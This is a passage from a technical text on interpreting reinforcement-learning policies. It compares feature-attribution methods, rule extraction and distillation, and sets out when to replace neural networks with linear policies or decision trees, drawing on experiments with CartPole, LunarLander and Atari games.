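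### Telling usable rules from faithful ones

A report should give the fidelity and return of the version that people will read. For MountainCar, the rule "push the way the car is moving" is readable, but only the less readable one-unit program is exact. The same is true of the ten Mario rules and their refinements.

The number of tests can be a poor guide to readability. Orfanos and Lelis print a pendulum-balancing program with only one test, but it contains 28 numbers, and its two leaves combine the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. It is better to count every number a reader needs and to check that each input has a meaning.

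Some rules are redundant and can be removed. In the Mario list, the ninth rule is to jump if a certain square is empty, and the tenth is to jump in all remaining cases, so the ninth has no effect. In an exact tree, a solver can find tests whose results are already determined by the tests above them.

Repeating the extraction with different data or settings shows how much the rules depend on the method. Across five repetitions on XOR, the DeepRED variant averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of about 16,000, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Koul and colleagues extracted two machines from a network that had learned to recognise strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. The machine extracted with eight code units had 115 states and was 96% accurate, while the one extracted with 16 had four states and was 100% accurate. An unexpectedly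 large rule set may therefore mean that the extraction went slightly wrong, even if the network is simple.

The most direct way to check extracted rules is to give them to someone along with a few new states. That person should be able to predict the network's action in each state and name a small change that would reverse it. Running the network on the changed state will show whether they are right.

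## Scoring the inputs behind a decision

Extracted rules describe a policy's behaviour in many states at once, but an engineer may only want to know why the policy took a particular action. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in a single decision, and it works even on networks too large to turn into readable rules. This share can be defined in several ways, and the scores depend on the definition.

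### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

A tiny change in the state usually doesn't change a CartPole policy's action, so attribution methods instead explain a number used to choose the action. This number, written f(s) for state s, can be the score for right minus the score for left, or the probability of pushing right.

The gradient is the rate at which f changes when one input changes and the others stay the same:

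gradientᵢ = ∂f / ∂sᵢ

For the linear CartPole rule, the gradients are the weights (1.0, 1.7, 19 and 3.5) in every state. For a ReLU network, the gradients are the weights in the formula for the current linear region. They can be used to calculate exactly how changing an input would change the output, until a unit switches on or off. For example, if the output is ReLU(v) and v is −0.01, the gradient is 0, although increasing v by 0.02 would switch the unit on.

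LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers a wider neighbourhood. It makes random variations z of the state, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ k(s, z) · [f(z) − (b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

The factor k(s, z) gives more weight to variations z that are close to s. The fitted weights w are the scores. For ReLU(v) with variations spread evenly around zero, the best slope is 0.5, halfway between the true slopes of 0 for negative v and 1 for positive v. The user chooses how far the variations spread, and this choice can change the scores.

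Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. To get v(C), we keep the inputs in C at their current values, fill in the others from recorded states, and average the resulting values of f. In effect, we reveal the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average how much f changes when we reveal input i. The scores add up to f(s) minus the average of f, a property called completeness.

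Four inputs form 16 sets. With 1,000 recorded states, the CartPole network would need 16,000 runs, or about 72 million multiplications, which a computer finishes in moments. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so programs usually sample them. The best-known software for this is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

### Why linear policies gain little

In a weighted sum, revealing an input changes the total by the same amount whichever inputs we have already revealed. If the inputs are independent, the Shapley value is therefore

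φᵢ = wᵢ · (sᵢ − average of sᵢ)

Suppose all four CartPole inputs average zero. In the example state, the scores are 0.10 for the cart's position, 0.34 for its velocity, 0.95 for the pole's angle and −1.05 for its angular velocity. They add up to 0.34, the sum we calculated at the start. Anyone who has the weights and the averages can work out these scores without special software.

The scores also have the same problems as the weights. In the earlier example of a sensor that measures only the floor's tilt, a reading of 0.20 gets a score of −19 × 0.20 = −3.8. The arithmetic is correct, but a tilted floor is not a reason to push left. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give non-zero scores to suppressors like this sensor.

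### Equal scores from different policies

This example uses four policies, each with two on-or-off inputs, A and B. A policy outputs 1 if it acts and 0 if it doesn't. Both inputs are on in the decision we are scoring and off in the baseline we compare it with.

| When the policy acts | Output now | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are present | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
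| Either is present | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one is present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last input we add raises the output from 0 to 1 in the "both" policy, and the first does so in the "either" policy. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.5 in these two policies, but removing A changes the decision only in the "both" policy. In the "exactly one" policy, adding A raises the output if A comes first and lowers it if A comes second, so A's score is zero even though removing it changes the decision.

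Attribution therefore doesn't necessarily answer a what-if question, which is the kind of question people could hardly answer for a tiny network. Gradients don't settle how to score the inputs either, because they depend on how the network behaves between "off" and "on". ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) both compute "both are present", but when both inputs are on, the gradient for each input is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

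Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a more general limit. Under certain conditions, attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves near a given input. The conditions are as follows:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores. SHAP qualifies, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the current input.
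- The possible models include ones that can bend enough between the baseline and the current input. Ordinary neural networks easily qualify, but linear models don't.
- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The inputs are continuous or can take many values. The on-or-off example illustrates the problem but is not a case of the theorem.

Two small networks with one continuous input show how this happens:

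f₁(v) = ReLU(v + 1)

f₂(v) = 1.5·ReLU(v + 1) − 2.5·ReLU(v + 0.2)

If the baseline is v = −1 and the current value is v = 0, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. There is only one input, so any complete method must give it a score of 1 in both networks. But if v increases to 0.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.9. The score does not show that the second network bends at v = −0.2, between the baseline and the current value.

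The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common. If a policy is almost linear between the baseline and the current state, its Shapley values will be a good guide to small changes. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and in this example they give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model. Running the model repeatedly to find out can then work better than a more elaborate attribution method.

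### The baseline and correlated inputs

If the cart had spent most of the recorded episodes right of centre, at an average position of 0.30, the position's Shapley value in the example state would be 1.0 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.20 instead of 0.10. Position would then count as a reason to push left, although the policy and the state are the same.

The best baseline depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether removing A would change the decision when B is present, we can compare "both present" with "only B present". A then scores 1 in the "both" policy and 0 in the "either" policy, which is correct. But we can get the same answer by running the policy once without A.

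Correlated inputs require another choice. When we hide an input, we can fill it in from any recorded state, as if the inputs were independent. Or we can use only recorded states that match the inputs we still see. Take the two angle sensors that always agree, with a reading of 0.05 and an average of zero, and suppose the angle is unrelated to the other inputs:

| Weights on the two sensors | Scores if filled in independently | Scores if filled in from matching states |
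|---|---|---|
| 19 and 0 | 0.95 and 0 | 0.475 and 0.475 |
| 100 and −81 | 5.00 and −4.05 | 0.475 and 0.475 |

The independent version shows which sensor the policy uses, and an engineer needs to know this in case a sensor breaks. It does this by running the policy on impossible states in which the sensors give conflicting readings, and a network may behave strangely there. The matching version avoids impossible states, but it gives half the credit to a sensor with a weight of zero. In Pong, the opponent's height closely follows the ball's, so the matching version would give the two inputs similar scores whichever one the network used.

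According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier studies that applied SHAP to policies assumed the inputs were independent, because the SHAP package offered only that version. A report on a policy should therefore state which version of SHAP produced the scores.

### Explaining the action, the value or the return

Beechey and colleagues point out that researchers have not always distinguished between the different things that input scores can explain. Scores for the action show which inputs moved the policy towards its choice. Scores for the value function, which predicts the return from each state, show which inputs moved that prediction. Neither kind of score shows which inputs the policy needs to perform well.

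One example has four squares in two rows. The best action is always to go north, and the return is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either in the upper row. An agent that doesn't know its position would predict the average, 8.5. If it learns that it is in the lower row, the prediction falls to 8, whether or not it already knows its column. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5. But the agent goes north either way, so knowing the row changes neither its action nor its return.

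In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function predicts zero in every position. All nine squares then get a score of zero, even when two of the opponent's marks determine where the player has to block.

Scores for the action can also mislead because an input can change the action without changing the return. For example, if a driver turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short, the sign should score high for the action and zero for the return.

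To score how much each input contributes to the return, Beechey and colleagues hide some inputs from the policy and measure the return it earns. With those inputs hidden, the policy chooses actions using its action probabilities averaged over the states that match the visible inputs. Averaging the action numbers would be meaningless because they are only labels. In the four-square example, this method gives both coordinates a score of zero.

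This method can also give an input a negative score. In one task, a taxi has to collect a passenger and then drive to a destination. Before the pick-up, including the destination as an input lowers the return, because a policy that receives the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to head for the destination too early.

This takes much more computation, because every set of hidden inputs needs its own test episodes and an estimate of which states match. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes faster approximations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) warns against hiding only a few inputs at a time to save computation, because the results are then no longer true Shapley values.

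A patient who contests a dose needs scores for the action. An engineer deciding which sensor deserves a backup needs scores for the return.

### Testing the stories that people tell

For policies that see images, attribution usually produces a saliency map, a picture with the important areas highlighted. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, based on such maps, about game-playing policies. All 46 rested on the assumption that the policy was focusing on the highlighted areas, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental support.

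Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They trained a network for each of two Atari games, using versions of the games whose state they could edit directly. They could move a brick or an enemy and still get a normal picture, whereas saliency methods typically blur or mask pixels, which produces pictures that the game never shows.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks, and a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks lit up on the map. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location and not just on the tunnel itself. It faded when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. If the policy had learned to aim at tunnels, as a popular explanation holds, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel.

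In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the return over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the player died early, so the display did matter, as its brightness suggested. But its brightness stayed much the same whichever change they made, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27) with changes in return, so the map was a poor guide to how much harm a change would do.

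The third explanation was that enemies light up when they come close because the policy has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between brightness and distance for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. Atrey and colleagues describe this as no correlation, although two of the five were statistically significant, with opposite signs. When the researchers themselves moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

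These networks are larger than those used for CartPole, and the study covers only one network per game. Similar tests are easier on a small policy because an engineer can set its inputs directly.

### How data scientists read the scores

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether professionals use attribution tools well. They planted faults in a dataset for predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

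They first watched 11 data scientists explore a model of this data. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for models that add up one curve per input. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the study covered, and only four participants noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One checked the ages separately and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The two methods agreed because both relied on the same faulty data.

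The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real explanations, and the others saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs seemed the most important. People who saw the rearranged names were less confident in the model. But they did not find the explanations significantly less reasonable, express significantly more suspicions, or rate the model as less ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was more ready than not.

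Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores for a single prediction measured, and 55% did not understand them at all. People using SHAP answered fewer factual questions correctly than people using the other tool, and found the work more demanding. The comparison is slightly uneven because SHAP explained a different model, made of many decision trees, but the two models were about equally accurate. Neither model was a neural network or a policy, but people would probably have difficulty reading the charts for those too.

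More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues also found that the tools' popularity encouraged some people to trust charts they didn't understand.

### Building a simpler policy from the scores

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), Qian, Nguyen and colleagues tried using Shapley values to choose the examples for distillation. They calculated the values for each recorded state and grouped states with similar values, making as many groups as there were actions. For every pair of groups, they picked a state about equally far from both centres, since the policy should be close to switching actions there. They then labelled each chosen state with the network's action and fitted a tree or formula to these examples.

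MsPacman has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the method learned its policy for the game from 36 examples. RoadRunner, another Atari game, has 18 actions and 153 pairs. One of the RoadRunner trees matched its network in only 54.7% of states but earned a higher return than the network. In MsPacman, a logistic regression matched the network in 82.9% of states but performed poorly.

That paper appears to be an earlier version of ReShap, whose copies we discussed under distillation. The two share a lead author and much of their method and wording. But in the 2026 version, Qian and colleagues fit the copies to every recorded state, and the Shapley values no longer influence the copies. ReShap is now ordinary distillation, with attribution scores added to help people interpret the result.

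The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of its network's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the networks.

| Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
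| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

In the last row, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73%, but the logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. This suits a model meant to replace the network better than one meant to explain it.

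The human study is weak evidence. Fifty people read a MsPacman tree, worked out its action in four states, and then rated their trust in it. The paper gives the results only as charts. The four questions list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in the 2025 paper, whereas the new tree starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Participants therefore seem to have read the old tree. Either way, they were predicting the tree's actions, not the network's.

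### Using attribution on a small policy

Attribution is most useful for finding inputs that a policy ignores or that it shouldn't be using. Two of the Atari networks in the ReShap study chose the same action throughout, and their scores were close to zero for every input. In LunarLander, the craft's vertical speed had the highest average score in all three networks, which is reassuring because the task requires a soft landing.

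An input can score zero and still decide the action, as the "exactly one" policy shows, so a low score is only a reason to look further. If all the first-layer weights from an input are zero, the network ignores it. Otherwise, we can vary the input across its range in many recorded states and see whether the action ever changes, or use a solver to prove that it can't.

Testing a suspicious input means changing it for whole episodes and comparing the returns, as Atrey and colleagues did with the displayed score. The change should be one that could happen in practice, such as a stuck sensor. Even if the return stays the same, the actions are worth checking, because the input may affect choices between equally good options.

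Some further checks show how far to trust the scores themselves:

- Repeat the calculation with another reasonable baseline. For correlated inputs, compare the independent and matching versions, or score the inputs as a group.
- If the method uses random samples, run it again on the same network. For LIME, also check how closely the linear formula fits the network's outputs near the state.
- Train the network again with different random numbers. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, scores from retrained networks had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. Retrained networks may really use different inputs, so the scores describe one network and not the task.
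- Show readers a scrambled set of scores among the real ones. If they find it equally convincing, they are not getting much from the real scores.

To find out what would change the action, it is simpler to test changes directly. A CartPole policy has four inputs, so eight runs cover a small increase and a small decrease in each. A table of the eight resulting actions shows exactly how the policy responds to each change, and readers can understand it without knowing what a Shapley value is.

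## When to replace the network with a simpler policy

An engineer needs these checks on copies, rules and scores because the network still chooses the actions. If a policy that people can read performs well enough, replacing the network with it makes most of the checks unnecessary.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case for replacement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which is mostly about single predictions such as risk scores. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. If a simple explanation matched the network in every case, we could use it in the network's place. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which.

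Rudin also argues that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that American courts use. Rudin reasons that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin concludes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

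A good simple policy may not exist for a given task, or may exist but be too hard to find. Better training methods help only in the second case. Both problems are more serious for policies than for risk scores, because a policy's mistakes change the states that follow and there is usually no table of correct actions to fit a tree to.

### Forty thousand copied policies

Kohler and colleagues measured how much return we lose by using simple policies. They took trained networks from a public collection for 16 tasks: eight simple control tasks such as CartPole, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with object positions as inputs. They then trained 15 types of policy to imitate the networks: a linear policy, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and small ReLU networks in four sizes. Repeating this with different imitation methods and amounts of data gave about 40,000 policies,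 of which about 35,000 were for the simple control tasks and only 400 were for Atari.

To compare the policies, the researchers rewrote each one as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. They measured the program's time per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Rewriting the policies was essential because, in their usual packaged form, small and large policies of the same type got almost identical scores.

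Trees beat networks on time, but networks could beat trees on size. The type with the best trade-off between return and readability also varied by task, whichever measure the researchers used. It was a network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Up to a point, simplifying the LunarLander policies did not reduce their return, and only the simpler policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a size limit can help a policy generalise.

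Computing time and size in bytes are only substitutes for tests with people. The researchers checked that these measures broadly agree with earlier user studies, but a similar measure, Slack and colleagues' count of operations, predicted people's speed better than their accuracy. A short program would also score well on both measures even if its inputs were obscure.

The best student on LunarLander was much smaller than the network it replaced, so the result is not evidence for keeping a network of the usual size. The students' hidden layers had at most 16 units. A LunarLander network with two hidden layers of 16 units has 484 parameters, compared with 4,996 for one with two layers of 64. But 484 parameters is still far more than people could handle in Slack and colleagues' study.

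No copy solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. To find out which tasks have good readable policies, the researchers trained a model to predict the readability scores from seven facts about each task. The number of inputs was the best predictor, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. This is partly because every extra input adds weights to a linear policy or a network. With only 16 tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of inputs from other things that make Seaquest difficult.

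The failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no simple policy exists for it. The researchers repeated each copying method only five times on the Atari games, compared with 50 on the simple control tasks. Seaquest's many constant inputs may also have contributed to the failure.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a solver takes to verify the small networks. For each task they generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a given range leads to an action in a given range. They timed only the queries where the answer was no, because engineers hope for that answer. A "no" could prove, for example, that a spacecraft close to the ground never fires its engine towards the ground. The time fell exponentially as the networks got simpler. A smaller network can therefore be useful even if nobody can read it, although random queries may not be typical of those that matter for safety.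 The researchers did not time trees, which need a different solver.

### How far linear policies go

A good linear policy is easier to search for than a good tree, because a small change to a weight usually changes the policy's behaviour only slightly. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of their paper on linear policies, Mania, Guy and Recht use the random search mentioned earlier, which needs no network. The search starts with all the weights at zero, tries adding and subtracting each random change, and moves the weights towards the versions with higher returns.

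They tried this on six simulated robots and counted how many episodes it took to reach a set return. The figures for networks come from earlier papers that used TRPO, a standard training algorithm:

| Robot | Return to reach | Episodes with a linear policy | Episodes with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | no figure |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
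| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | no figure |

Linear policies reached the target on all six robots. Speed could be compared with the networks on four of them, and the linear policies were faster on three. The best linear policies for the Humanoid had returns above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time.

To get these results, Mania and colleagues rescaled the inputs, and without this they could not train a linear policy for Humanoid. For four of the robots, they left the bonus for staying upright out of training but counted it in the final scores. They also tuned the settings separately for each robot and reported results for the fastest settings, averaged over three training runs. When they repeated the training with a hundred random seeds, the results varied widely, and some policies moved with a poor gait.

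A simpler policy can reach the target and still score below the best network. The half-cheetah network that Ringer and Tokic copied earned 8,898, more than twice the target here, though the versions of the task may differ. Replacing a Humanoid network with a linear policy also does little to help a human reader, because the linear policy still has thousands of weights.

### What is provable about small trees

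In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin prove that mazes have simple optimal policies. A maze with k obstacles in d dimensions always has an optimal policy that is an oblique tree with depth at most proportional to log k + 2ᵈ.

To prove this in two dimensions, we extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, and an optimal route can always go from one cell corner to another. A standard shortest-path algorithm gives the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree first finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the set of possible cells. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the cell's four corners and sends the agent to the one with the shortest total.

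With ten obstacles, there are at most 21 lines in each direction, which make 22 columns and 22 rows. Five tests are enough to find the column, five more find the row, and three comparisons then pick the corner, for a total of 13. But there can be 484 cells, and each needs its own comparisons, so the whole tree can have thousands of tests. A person could follow one decision but would struggle to understand the policy as a whole. Kohler and colleagues similarly object that the proof assumes such trees are interpretable.

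The theorem also applies only if the designer knows the whole maze, the obstacles are boxes lined up with the axes, and every move either always succeeds or has the same chance of failing everywhere. The number of corners per cell doubles with each dimension, so a ten-dimensional maze can have 1,024 corners to compare at each cell.

For other small tasks, a computer can find the best tree of a given size and prove that it is the best. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method that chooses how often the policy takes each action a in each state s, written x(s, a), to maximise

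Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward. The frequencies must be consistent with how the task moves from state to state, and the actions must come from a tree of the chosen size. While searching, the solver also lowers a limit on what any such tree could earn. When the best tree so far reaches this limit, the search is over.

The trees used at most seven tests and came close to the best possible policy on eight of 13 tasks. On one of these, a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree with seven tests did as well as a 68-test tree that exactly reproduced an optimal policy. The performance lost by using a simpler policy can also be calculated. On a slippery four-by-four grid, where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, the best tree scored 0.96 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. The solver took two seconds to prove that no tree with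 three levels of tests does better.

Copying did much worse on the 12-by-12 version of this grid, where a tree copied with VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver's tree scored 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of the tree's few leaves there. But the copied tree followed a simpler route that never reached that area, and it had too few other leaves to avoid holes on the left.

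The method needs the exact probability of every change of state, so a simulator isn't enough. It also slows down quickly on larger tasks. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent (2,424 states), the solver's tree scored 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's scored 0.80. The solver proved its tree optimal within the time limit on seven of the 13 tasks.

### Training a tree directly

Without an exact model of the task, the usual way to improve a policy is to work out how the return changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters accordingly. This works badly for decision trees because a small change to a threshold usually alters none of the recorded decisions, and when it does alter one, the action switches completely.

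Silva and colleagues get around this by training a soft tree. Each test computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ)))

Here, s is the state, β the weights, φ the threshold and α the steepness. The tree follows both branches at once, weighting the "yes" branch by μ and the "no" branch by 1 − μ. After training, the researchers harden the tree so that each test keeps only the input with the largest weight and each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

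Suppose a soft CartPole test has weights of 0.9 on the pole's angle and 0.8 on its angular velocity, a threshold of 0 and a steepness of 10, and "yes" means push right. In the example state, the angle is 0.05 and the angular velocity is −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.045 − 0.24 = −0.195, so μ is about 0.12 and the tree strongly favours pushing left. The hardened test uses only the angle, which is above the threshold, so it pushes right.

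Silva and colleagues report these returns:

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The soft LunarLander tree did slightly better than the network, but each of its tests combines all eight inputs and every decision uses every leaf, so it can't be read like an ordinary tree. Hardening the tree made it readable but lowered its return by 186 points. A report that gave the soft tree's return alongside a drawing of the hardened tree would badly mislead readers.

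Hardening did little harm in the wildfire task, where two drones must stay close to two spreading fires. The hardened tree lost far fewer points than the network. The tree never moves the drones south or east, which makes sense because the simulated fires always spread north-west. The last column is a weak test of copying, since the researchers fitted those trees without DAgger. As we saw, other researchers copied a CartPole network with only three tests and kept a perfect return.

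Vos and Verwer avoid hardening the tests by never softening them. Their method, DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), starts with a single leaf that gives all actions the same probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
2. Work out how the action probabilities in each recorded state should change.
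3. Fit a completely new tree to the changed probabilities, and keep it if it is an improvement.

Every ten rounds, the program tests a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most likely action, and it returns the best version tested at the end.

With trees limited to 16 leaves, either DTPO or VIPER beat both networks on four of 17 tasks. The two methods failed on different tasks. In a three-dimensional navigation task, VIPER's teacher never learned to reach the goal, so VIPER scored 0 while DTPO scored 49.3. On the slippery 12-by-12 grid, DTPO scored 0.15 and VIPER 0.62. If one method produces a poor tree, the other is therefore worth trying before giving up on trees.

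Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, use another approach. Their tree makes ordinary hard decisions when it acts, but the training program calculates its adjustments as if each test were smooth. The tree they train is therefore exactly the tree that people read. These are the average returns:

| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Copied tree, 8 levels | Hardened soft tree |
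|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |

The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting tests and leaves, and the copied trees averaged about 290. Hardened soft trees did worst on every task. Their CartPole return was 128 here but 499.5 in Silva and colleagues' experiments, so the method seems unreliable even on an easy task.

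LunarLander is the clearest case where a simple policy exists but is hard to find. The directly trained tree scores almost 300 points below the network. Yet the hand-written controller in Kundu's experiments scores 256.6, and Orfanos solved the task with trees that had two levels of tests, some on weighted sums. The directly trained tree therefore falls short because of its training method or its restriction to single-input tests, not because the task needs thousands of parameters.

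Marton and colleagues expect trees to do best when the inputs are categories, such as whether a square contains lava, and their results on grid tasks fit this. In a task where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, the tree's average return was 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network.

A different grid task is a good example of what replacing a network can gain. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task, but none of its tests involved finding the goal. It kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck. Networks failed in the same way, but their returns during training didn't show this. After retraining with random positions, the tree included a test for the goal and solved the new versions too.

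### Why building a tree test by test is hard

Kohler, Akrour and Preux studied a method in which an ordinary learning algorithm builds the tree. The algorithm starts with only the full range of each input. It can then either run a test, such as whether x is at most 1, to narrow one range, or move the agent. After each move, the program discards the test results and starts again from the full ranges. The tests become the tree's internal nodes and the moves become its leaves. A fixed reward for each test controls the tree's size.

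For the result to be a tree, each choice can depend only on the current ranges. If the algorithm could use the exact state, it could choose the right move without running any tests. This restriction means the algorithm must learn from partial information, because different states look the same until a test separates them.

Learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate how good each choice is in each situation. Here, the estimate for "no tests yet" is an average over all the states the agent might be in. Changing the policy changes how often the agent visits each state, and therefore the average, so improving one estimate can make others wrong. Even with a complete model of the task, finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general.

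The researchers tested this on the two-by-two grid described earlier, where a tree with one test is optimal. Q-learning found that tree in 3% of runs, compared with 50% when it could use the exact state. With a reward of 0.5 per test, Q-learning nearly always ended up with a policy that always moves in the same direction, which has a value of about 50, while the best tree has a value of about 74.

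They then tried a task in which the next state doesn't depend on the action, so the averages stay fixed. The algorithms now consistently found the best tree. This supports the explanation, since the algorithms still had to choose tests.

The same difficulty appeared with trees of at most two levels of tests in a version of CartPole where the maximum return is 200. With the best settings, two algorithms that built trees this way averaged 139 and 53. They occasionally found good trees, the best of which scored 175, but the most common results were trivial policies that scored around 10. A typical tree copied from a network scored 185, and the best scored 200.

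Kohler, Akrour and Preux therefore recommend either copying a network or fixing the shape of the tree before training. Their result doesn't count against Marton and colleagues' method, which fixes the tree's maximum shape before training and adjusts all the tests together.

### An order of decisions

Before training anything, an engineer should decide how large a drop in return is acceptable. Average return alone isn't enough to judge whether a policy meets that standard, because a CartPole average of 490 could mean that the pole falls slightly early in every episode or almost immediately in one episode out of 50. Every candidate policy should run on the same test episodes, which should include unusual starting states.

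1. **Try a linear policy.** Rescale the inputs, train with at least ten random seeds, and compare the best policy with a trivial one, such as always taking the same action. Test the winner again on new episodes. Then remove inputs that make no difference and check that a reader can name the rest. If there are still hundreds of weights, the policy may be easier to analyse than a network, but people won't be able to read it.

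2. **Try a small tree.** This can come first if the inputs are mostly categories. Start with a limit of about 16 leaves. If the task has at most a few hundred states and its rules are fully known, use a solver, which may also prove that no tree of this size is good enough. Otherwise, train the tree directly with more than one method. Measure the return of the hard tree that people will read, and look for tests that make sense only in the training environment, such as following a particular wall.

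3. **Copy a network into a tree.** Check first that the network performs well and can recover from unusual states. Use DAgger or VIPER with the same limit on leaves, and raise the limit gradually. If the return stays low, allow tests on the difference between two inputs or on short weighted sums. Judge the copy by its own return and safety tests.

4. **Keep a network only if the lost return matters.** On LunarLander, a drop from 241 to −57 clearly matters, because the usual mark for solving the task is 200. A gap of one or two points on CartPole doesn't. Even when a network is necessary, try one with 8 or 16 units per layer before accepting 64, and check whether the smaller one is quicker to verify.

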